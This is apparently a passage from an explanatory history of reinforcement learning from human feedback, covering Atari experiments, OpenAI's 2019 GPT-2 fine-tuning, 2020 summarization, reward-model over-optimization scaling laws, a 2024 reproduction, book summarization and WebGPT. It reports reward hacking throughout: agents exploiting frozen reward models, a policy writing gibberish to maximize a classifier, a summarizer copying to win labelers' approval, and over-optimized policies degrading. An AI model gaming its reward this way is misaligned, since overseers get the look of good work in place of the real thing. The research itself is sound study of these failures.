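| Enduro | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 11 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 21,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 |

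Ibarz and colleagues claimed superhuman performance on Pong and Enduro. The human tester was easy to beat on Pong, averaging −8, which means losing most games. The Breakout score in their table also exceeds the tester's average, but they did not count it as superhuman, and scores on that game varied greatly from run to run. On five other games, the agent trained with comparisons scored less than half as much as the tester.

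The Seaquest results show a limit of learning from comparisons, which record which clip a person prefers but not by how much. A person who prefers a reward of 11 to a reward of 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10. The reward model can learn the size of the difference only if it sees other clips with rewards in between. In Seaquest, the agent shoots enemies from a submarine but earns far more by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface. The reward model did not capture how much more the divers were worth, and the agent never learned to surface.

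### When the labels or the reward model went wrong

In 2018, human labels beat the oracle's only on BeamRider and were clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Part of the reason was ordinary labelling error, at a rate between 5% and 10%, which was especially harmful in Montezuma's Revenge. People also rewarded what they thought would help. This had helped the agent on Ant and Enduro in 2017. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, contractors marked down clips in which the explorer died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. The contractors had been told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

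Ibarz and colleagues also tested for over-optimization by training new agents against frozen reward models from their successful runs. These agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward model kept learning alongside them, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they exploited the frozen models' errors.

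Even with continued labelling, the reward model's output and the true score diverged for a while in some runs, especially when the labels contained many errors. The exploitation lasted only when the reward model was frozen.

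## What happened when the method was first applied to language models in 2019?

Christiano first tried to use RLHF on a language model in mid-2017, around the time the Atari paper appeared. Alec Radford, who later led the first GPT papers at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. LSTMs were a standard design for language models before the transformer, the architecture behind GPT. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

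Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that summer. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. Christiano recalled that Irving was more convinced than he was that they should do this with language models. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune them. Other people at OpenAI were developing GPT-2 at the same time, so the team had to build much of its own software for training large language models.

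OpenAI's safety team had about six people in 2018, according to Daniel Ziegler, who would become the first author of the 2019 paper. He had joined about four months before his interview in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), after two weeks of a PhD at Stanford. The team was trying to take the method that had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip and apply it to natural language. They were looking for a software engineer who could, among other things, build a website for collecting human data.

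By April 2019, OpenAI's safety researchers worked in four subteams, according to Irving's slides *Safety at OpenAI* (2019). The subteam working on learning from human feedback was called Reflection because it aimed for answers that people would endorse after thinking them over. Irving led it, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking (2024). His slides proposed amplification and debate for supervising very capable AI, but the team first had to show that RLHF worked on text.

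### How the team trained GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues published their results in September 2019. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and gave it four tasks. Two were to continue a passage of fiction in a particular style, and the other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. At about the same time, Florian Böhm and colleagues published a reward model for news summaries that was also learned from human evaluations.

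Freelance labelers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a prompt with four responses and picked the best. Someone who has already read a long article can judge four summaries for little more effort than two. The Bradley–Terry rule extends naturally to four options:

P(response b is chosen) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))

If all four responses have equal scores, each has a 25% chance. If one scores 1 point above the other three, its chance rises to about 48%.

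The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new, randomly initialized last layer, because judging text requires understanding language. The researchers rescaled its scores so that GPT-2's untuned responses averaged 0 with a variance of 1. A score of 2 therefore means that the reward model rated a response two standard deviations above untuned GPT-2's average.

The policy was a second copy of GPT-2. The team trained it with PPO on two million responses, while the reward model had at most 60,000 human comparisons to learn from. They tried several times to combine the two into one network, hoping that a reward model that improved along with the policy would be harder to exploit. These attempts failed because of the imbalance in the data. To keep the shared network good at scoring, they had to train it on the few human comparisons so many times that it overfitted, meaning it learned those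 examples but did worse on new ones.

### The KL penalty, worked through

The policy did not train on the reward model's score alone. It trained on

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for a response, π is the probability that the policy produces that response, ρ is the probability that the original model produces it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that r = 2 and β = 0.1, and that the policy is about 148 times as likely as the original model to write this response. The natural logarithm of 148 is 5, so

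R = 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5

The policy keeps three quarters of its reward. The team used β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. With the lower value, the same response would receive a reward of 1.85, so the policy could move further from GPT-2 with a smaller penalty. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, which gives the penalty its name.

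Under this formula, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r/β), the original model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. With β = 0.1, if two responses are equally likely under GPT-2 and one scores 0.5 higher, the best policy produces the higher-scoring one about 148 times as often. But a string of words that GPT-2 would almost never write needs an extremely high score to become common.

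To test what happens without the penalty, the researchers replaced the labelers with a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. A policy trained only to maximize the classifier's score wrote gibberish. After three unrelated fiction passages, it produced the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its outputs scored about 8 on average, equivalent to 99.97% confidence that they were positive. The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, but the policy still wrote gibberish, repeating the phrase "Love this ride instantly" many times.

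The penalty keeps the outputs varied and close to the kind of text that people have judged. In the style tasks, labelers judged only how positive or descriptive a passage was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Two training runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from GPT-2, so for these tasks the team adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance.

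### Five thousand comparisons for a change of style

For the style tasks, GPT-2 received 32 to 64 tokens from a novel and wrote the next 24. In one task, labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, and in the other, the most "vividly descriptive" one. Labelers preferred text from the model tuned on 5,000 comparisons to the untuned model's text 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description.

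One published sample begins with three people walking up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. Untuned GPT-2 continued with ordinary dialogue. In all three continuations from the model trained on positive sentiment, the man behind the counter smiles. The smiles are what the labelers asked for, but adding a smile is also about the easiest way to make a scene happier.

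Quadrupling the comparisons to 20,000 made almost no difference. It also didn't matter whether labelers judged only the untuned model's text (offline collection) or kept judging the policy's text as it trained (online collection). The researchers suspected that GPT-2 had already learned to represent sentiment well, so a few examples were enough to steer it. Labelers preferred text from the model trained on their choices to text from the model trained on the Amazon classifier 77% of the time, even though the classifier had learned from a large set of reviews.

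As the researchers acknowledged, the same pool of labelers supplied the training data and judged the results. These percentages therefore show that the model learned to please the labelers, but not that pleasing them was the right goal. This hardly matters for sentiment, since most people can recognize a cheerful sentence, but it mattered a great deal for summaries.

### A summarizer that copied

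For summarization, the policy read up to 500 tokens of an article or post and wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens. Each of the main models needed 60,000 comparisons, and the best results required collecting them online, while the policy was training. Labelers preferred the Reddit model trained online to one trained offline 64% of the time according to the paper's results section, though its introduction gives 71%. For each of 1,024 test articles, three labelers compared summaries, and the researchers counted the majority choice.

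| Main model compared with | Reddit posts: main model preferred | News articles: main model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 with supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The summarization model beat human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time, but it lost to a rule that copies the first three sentences, which beat the human summaries 97% of the time. The researchers called these results "worrisome" and examined the model's summaries. They found that the model was also mostly copying. In its summaries of Reddit posts, 71% of the sentences came word for word from the post, and in its summaries of news articles, 98% came word for word from the article.

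The summarization model copied selectively. On news articles, it opened its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". Untuned GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the researchers could not attribute this selectivity to the reward model.

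One advantage of copying was that the summaries were usually true. The researchers checked summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles and counted those that made only claims the source supported. The copying model passed on 26 posts and 29 articles. GPT-2 with supervised fine-tuning, which wrote its own sentences, passed on 8 posts and 19 articles. It often swapped names or merged two sentences into a false one. Untuned GPT-2 passed on 6 of each.

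The team also applied RLHF to the model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. That version copied far fewer whole sentences, 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, and had the best ROUGE scores of any model they trained. But it was hardly more accurate than the model with supervised fine-tuning alone, and labelers preferred the pure copier to it at least 74% of the time.

### Why labelers rewarded copying

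OpenAI instructed labelers to pick summaries that were useful, accurate and made sense on their own, and to penalize anything that did not appear in the source. The instructions did not mention copying. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 sometimes copied from the source, and those summaries were accurate, so labelers chose them and training reinforced the copying. The researchers accepted this explanation but thought it incomplete, because it does not explain why labelers chose copied text over accurate human summaries.

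The researchers attributed the rest of the labelers' preference for copied summaries to speed. A labeler has to read the article closely to check whether a paraphrase is faithful, but can spot a copied sentence in seconds. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, described the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". The researchers preferred the human summaries, which they found accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

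Some of the human summaries were poor. Reddit users had written them quickly at the end of their own posts, and one reduced several paragraphs about a singer to "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A careful reader could reasonably have preferred three copied sentences to that. Poor summaries are a weaker explanation for the news results, where labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human summary 89% of the time.

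The researchers measured how often two people chose the same response out of four. For each task, they took 100 questions that five labelers had answered, and two authors answered them too.

| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers, but the appendix gives them as the agreement between two labelers.

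Even the researchers, who shared an idea of the task and tried to be consistent, disagreed about summaries almost 40% of the time, partly because one summary may be accurate but dull and another lively but wrong in a detail. On sentiment, labelers agreed with the researchers slightly more than with one another, as expected if they applied the same standard less consistently. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another more than with the researchers. Labelers using the same shortcut would produce that pattern, but the evidence is weak because the researcher–labeler figures have a margin of about 5 points either way. If labelers did share a shortcut, collecting more labels would average out random mistakes but would also train the reward model to reproduce the shortcut more accurately.

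### The night the reward changed sign

During one run, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained towards whatever the reward model scored lowest. Usually this would produce nonsense, because a reversed KL penalty would also push the policy away from natural language. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty separately, and the two reversals cancelled out there. The policy was in effect training on

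R = −r − β log(π/ρ)

With the numbers used earlier, a response that scored −2 now earned 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, the same as a response that scored 2 had earned before. The policy was still pushed to write fluent English, but it was now rewarded for writing the text that labelers liked least.

The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep during training, so they noticed the problem only after it had finished. They called the bug remarkable because the output was "not gibberish but maximally bad".

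They suggested that something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, would have let labelers halt the run. The mistake also shows that the penalty protects only fluency, since it kept GPT-2 writing readable English whatever the reward was.

### The case for collecting labels in batches

Ziegler and colleagues thought poor data quality was the main limit on their results, and that collecting data online had made it worse. In the online runs, the system trained the reward model before the policy started and retrained it 19 more times as comparisons arrived. It kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers and paused the policy's training if answers fell behind schedule. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it.

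Labelers also had to answer quickly, typically within about 30 minutes of the policy writing a response. Scale AI checked freelancers by mixing in questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and it removed people who did badly. But by the time it caught a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The check also became less effective during training because its questions used text from untuned GPT-2, so they became easier to tell apart from the real questions as the policy changed.

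The researchers proposed a compromise, which OpenAI used in its next summarization project. Labelers would judge a large batch of responses from the original model, and the team would fit a reward model to their choices, freeze it and train the policy against it. Labelers would then judge a batch from the improved policy, and the cycle would repeat. Scale AI would have time to check each batch, and the researchers could fix one part of the system without running the others. The drawback is that the reward model stays frozen throughout each round, and agents in the 2018 Atari experiments had exploited the errors of a frozen reward model. The KL penalty and the next batch of judgements would limit this exploitation.

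They also wanted to ask labelers different questions, such as what was wrong with a summary or how to correct it, instead of which of four flawed summaries was best. Two people who disagree about a summary's worst fault may still agree that both faults are real, which would make careless work easier to detect.

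## How did the 2020 summarization work improve on it?

In September 2020, OpenAI's Reflection team published a second attempt at summarizing Reddit posts. The 2019 model had won labelers over mostly by copying from the source text, so the team had to produce better summaries and show that labelers and researchers agreed on what "better" meant. Stiennon and colleagues changed the models, the training method and how they worked with labelers.

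### A larger model and a different starting point

The policies were GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 774 million for the GPT-2 model of 2019. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers used supervised learning to fine-tune each model on posts that ended with the writer's own short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They kept 123,169 of about 3 million such posts. They dropped every post whose summary had fewer than 24 or more than 48 tokens, so that length differences would matter less when people compared summaries.

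The reward model and the policy both started from this fine-tuned model, and the KL penalty now measured how far the policy had moved from it. In 2019, the one version that started from a supervised model had copied far less than the main models, so the new starting point probably helped prevent copying.

Stiennon and colleagues also changed PPO's value function, which estimates, token by token as the policy writes a summary, what score the finished text will get. PPO reinforces choices that turn out better than this estimate. In 2019 the policy and the value function shared one network, so early corrections to the estimates could damage the policy's ability to write. The team gave the value function its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model. In a direct test, separate networks earned clearly higher reward than a shared one but used more memory.

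### How the researchers trained the labelers

The team collected comparisons in large batches, as the 2019 paper had proposed, and retrained the reward model each time on all the comparisons so far. The first reward model learned from about 10,800 comparisons, and the full set grew to 64,832, which OpenAI released. The researchers said they had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to compare, and thought a simpler procedure could reproduce their results.

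The researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves and discussing their disagreements. They then hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. During paid training, new labelers sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

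The labelling website also made the copying shortcut harder to use. Labelers wrote down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the post. This exposed problems that a direct comparison would have hidden, because an ambiguous summary often looks clear to someone who has just read the original.

When comparing pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. Across the whole training set, the estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was lower, at 73%. In 2019, labelers had agreed with researchers about Reddit summaries much less often than researchers agreed with each other, although those figures came from four-way choices and are not directly comparable.

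Much of the remaining disagreement came from the task itself. Researchers reached about 95% agreement only when they had discussed the comparisons. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more summaries. Removing doubtful labels, such as those labelers had marked as uncertain, generally made the reward model less accurate.

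### Results on Reddit posts

Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for a supervised model ten times as large and roughly 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model.

Length accounts for part of the RLHF models' advantage. Their summaries were close to the maximum permitted length, and a longer summary can cover more of a post. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then set the lengths equal. The RLHF models' scores fell by about 5 percentage points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

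In a separate test, labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger RLHF model got the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for summaries written by Reddit users. The biggest gain was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes. RLHF also did not push this model back towards copying. Of the pairs of consecutive words in its summaries, 46% also appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for its supervised counterpart and 61% for the base model.

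The team tested the value network and model size separately, but not the closer work with labelers or the move to batches, so it is unknown how much each of those two changes contributed.

### What the reward model had learned

The researchers tested the reward model on altered summaries. When they swapped who did what in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and other labelers preferred it 84% of the time.

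The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, the model favoured the edit only 63% of the time, against 76% for people. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the smaller reward model usually gave a summary a higher score if "What should I do?" was added at the end. This is probably because about two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and many of their writers wanted advice.

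Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8. ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap, matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models but only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from the RLHF model.

### News articles without news training

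The researchers also ran the Reddit-trained models on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles without further training. Labelers rated the summaries' overall quality from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
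| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The RLHF model performed nearly as well as a same-size model trained on news summaries, although its own summaries were little more than half as long. The preferences it learned from Reddit posts seem to have been general enough to help on another kind of text.

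The first three sentences of the article scored highest, as they had in 2019. To find out why, the 2020 researchers examined 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred these sentences to the human reference. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer had assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it included information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably, so bad references may also partly explain why the 2019 labelers preferred copied news. The 2020 team trained on Reddit posts instead of news because copying is hard to beat on news.

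### What happens when training goes too far

The reward model was trained on only a narrow range of summaries, so the researchers tested how far they could optimize a policy against it before its scores became useless. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references.

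With a strong penalty, a policy stayed close to the supervised model and its summaries improved. Weakening the penalty let the policy move further away and raised its reward model scores. Because the reference summaries averaged zero, the Bradley–Terry rule predicted that a policy averaging 3 should win about 95% of comparisons with them. As the penalty weakened, real preferences first fell behind the predictions, then dropped while the predictions kept rising. At the weakest penalties, people liked the policies with higher scores less.

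Against this reward model, a policy trained with a penalty strength of β = 0.1 reached a KL divergence of 3.8 from the supervised model, and one trained with β = 0.05 reached 19. The most extreme policy reached about 250. Because summaries were at most 48 tokens long, that policy was, on average, at least 180 times as likely as the supervised model to choose each token it wrote. The researchers used β = 0.05 for their main results, and their 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at a divergence of 14.

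### Measuring over-optimization without people

Plotting this rise and fall precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a model. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they trained policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

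The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the curve well:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and R is the gold score, set to zero at the start. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the penalty strength. R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at about 0.9 when d = 4.5, a divergence of about 20. Past a divergence of about 148, the policy is worse than before training.

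Larger proxy models had a smaller β but almost the same α. If β falls to 0.15 in the example, the peak moves to a divergence of about 106 and the best gold score rises to 1.5. A better reward model therefore lets a policy train for longer and gain more before its gold score starts to fall. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even large reward models were barely better than chance. The effect of data was less regular than that of model size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work did not identify an explicit law for the effect of data.

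Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the policy producing outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy will eventually write answers that are far too long. Under simple assumptions, ordinary noise in the reward model should make the true score rise more slowly than predicted, but not fall.

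Unexpectedly, policies trained with and without a KL penalty had the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their training settings. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimize more, although they tried only two sizes.

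*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It fits the 2022 formula to these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, although a simple quadratic curve fits about as well.

The gold model only stands in for people, so these experiments cannot capture cases where the human labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues gave the example of the 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

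### A reproduction in 2024

Because OpenAI released its comparisons, outsiders could repeat the training. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did so in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, using Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran everything with four random seeds and documented more than 20 details that affect the outcome. For example, the reward model's score is valid only at the marker that ends a summary, so they gave summaries that never ended a fixed reward of −1.

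As in 2020, larger models produced better reward models and better final summaries. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the Reddit users' summaries nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. RLHF summaries were longer than those from supervised fine-tuning, but they won more often at every length. The judge's preference also rose with length, so the judge may have had a length bias. Huang and colleagues reused OpenAI's comparisons and had no human judges, so they confirmed the training method but not the quality of the original labels.

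Their smallest models also showed over-optimization. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached divergences of about 50 and 85 and earned higher rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. One of these two models had learned to write without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

### The missing comparison with demonstrations

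Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning in 2020 took about 320 GPU-days, compared with about one for an Atari run in 2017. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of labeler hours and much of the researchers' own time.

RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on the data available, but some of its advantage may have come from better human work rather than from reinforcement learning. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free, while the RLHF models also learned from thousands of hours of careful, paid judgement. A fair test would have been to pay the same labelers to spend the same time writing good summaries, then fine-tune a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and called the test prohibitively expensive.

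In 2021, Wu and colleagues ran a version of the missing test on passages from books, using a 6-billion-parameter model. The same trained labelers wrote summaries and made comparisons. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries, but a model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. By then, written summaries were giving diminishing returns, and an extra comparison helped more than an extra summary.

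Comparisons were also quicker to make than written summaries. Each written example took about 6.5 minutes, 2.5 to read the passage and 4 to write the summary. A comparison took 1.5 minutes, and labelers usually made three per passage, which spread out the reading time. In practice each comparison took 1.8 minutes. RLHF's advantage was therefore larger when measured in labeling hours than in number of labels. These results support the 2020 conclusion, but they come from one model size and a different kind of text, so they don't establish how much of the Reddit result would have held.

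### Summarizing whole books

The 2021 book summarization project mainly aimed to train a model on a task that labelers could not easily judge. Labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. In the time they spent producing the project's labels, about 100,000 in total, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

GPT-3 could not read a whole book either, because it could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, the program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarized the result. This continued until one summary covered the whole book, usually three levels above the passages. At each step the model also saw the summaries that came just before, so it could follow the story.

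One model wrote the summaries at every level. Labelers wrote example summaries for supervised fine-tuning and compared the model's outputs for RLHF, which worked much as it had in 2020. Training began with passages from the openings of books, moved on to combining the first group of summaries, and only later covered whole books, because the upper levels are useless until the summaries below them make sense.

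The researchers tested the models on Goodreads' 40 most popular books published in 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events. RLHF clearly beat supervised fine-tuning at 175 billion parameters, and by a smaller margin at 6 billion. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best RLHF summary covered his election, the health care law and the killing of Osama bin Laden. The best supervised summary included a sentence introducing a woman called Laura, followed by her cancer diagnosis.

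Wu and colleagues presented the project as progress on scalable oversight. They described their method as a form of iterated amplification and also as recursive reward modeling, since the lower-level summaries help people judge the higher-level ones. Unlike the 2018 amplification experiments, the project used human judges, who supervised summaries of books they had not read. However, a fixed program still split the text, and the researchers left open how many real tasks people can divide this way.

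Splitting the book also caused mistakes. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The wider chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Small hints spread across a novel, such as signs of growing resentment, could also be lost because each was too minor to include in any one summary.

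Training on the whole process did not help either. Models trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well on full books as models trained on every level, and the last 175-billion-parameter model trained on every level was worse than the one before. The researchers could not explain this or rule out a bug. One possible cause was that labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

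The labelers also had no way to catch a mistake from a lower level. The researchers told them to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, and above the lowest level that text was other summaries. If a lower-level summary wrongly said that a character had received a marriage proposal, a labeler would have marked a higher-level summary repeating it as accurate. Wu and colleagues said they would have preferred to let labelers check the original book, but this would have complicated their software and the labelers' task, and their models could not take in enough text at once.

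## What did WebGPT add?

Answers to open questions are even harder to judge than book summaries, because an answer may depend on facts about any subject. In December 2021 Nakano and colleagues published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser and quoted sources to support its answers. Labelers could check an answer against the quoted passages. DeepMind soon trained its own model, GopherCite, to quote sources.

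### Where the project came from

OpenAI had attempted something similar years earlier with World of Bits, a project in which agents tried to use websites from the pixels on the screen. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the first author of the PPO paper, told the podcast Talk RL that the project was "way too early", and OpenAI abandoned it for a few years. GPT-3 made the idea practical because it works on text, and a program can extract most of a web page's information as text. The researchers also had a reason to return to the idea, since they soon noticed that they could not rely on GPT-3's facts. They began with short trivia questions, found it quite easy to improve the answers with web search, and moved on to questions that need a paragraph to answer.

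Schulman led WebGPT jointly with Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and Suchir Balaji. The four wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang, from the summarization projects, advised them. The acknowledgements credit Christiano and Beth Barnes with suggesting the project, and Amodei with suggesting work on factual errors in language models. Schulman said he had a smaller part in InstructGPT, the next project, mostly helping with the reinforcement learning software. He later led the creation of ChatGPT, according to his Stanford HAI profile.

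### A browser made of text

At each step the model received a written description of the browser's state, including the question, the text at its current position on the page and a list of its past actions. This description was its only memory of earlier steps. The model replied with one command.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine and shows the results |
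| Click | Follows a link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text appears |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Move around the page or return to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing, either to write an answer or to reject the question as nonsense or too controversial |

Browsing also stopped after a maximum number of actions (100 in the main evaluations) or when the quotations reached a length limit. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations.

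Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Other users had often answered them already, so the researchers removed links to Reddit and to Quora, a similar site. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or its reference answer.

### Judging support instead of truth

ELI5 questions cover science, history and current events, and Schulman said that the labelers did not necessarily know anything about these subjects. The researchers thought that researching every claim independently would be difficult and subjective, so they asked labelers to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. If an answer gives the year a bridge opened, for example, a labeler only has to check whether the quoted passage gives the same year and whether the website looks trustworthy.

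Each comparison still took about 10 minutes, against less than 2 in the book project. Labelers rated the sources, marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was, and compared the two answers on several qualities before giving an overall verdict. The instructions ranked unsupported information as the most important consideration, above whether the answer addressed the question.

The reward model learned only from the final verdict of better, worse or equal. The researchers tried training it to predict some of the other ratings too, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. Schulman called this a "frustrating finding" because people went through a long process and the training used one bit of information from it. He said the same thing had happened in other projects.

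Labelers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. These rates are close to those for Reddit summaries in 2020, although a summary is much easier to check. That suggests the references helped, but the researchers did not report how often labelers agreed on the same answers without references.

Contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations by answering questions in a graphical version of the same browser. They also made 21,548 comparisons. Fewer than 500 items in each set came from outside ELI5. At 15 minutes per demonstration and 10 per comparison, this took about 5,100 hours. Most of the 56 contractors had a university degree, and the five most active did about half the work, so a small group shaped much of what the reward model learned.

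### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

The team trained models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They began with supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, since GPT-3 had not learned the format of the browser's commands. They then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

One of the two ways OpenAI used WebGPT's reward model was to train the policy using PPO with a KL penalty, as in the summarization work. Because browsing was slow, the policy wrote 15 extra answers from the quotations collected in each session, which roughly halved the amount of experience that training needed.

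The other was best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The model answers a question n times, and the reward model picks the answer with the highest score. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of 4 answers would on average lie about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8, and the best of 64 about 2.3. Each fourfold increase in computing therefore raises the score by less than the one before.

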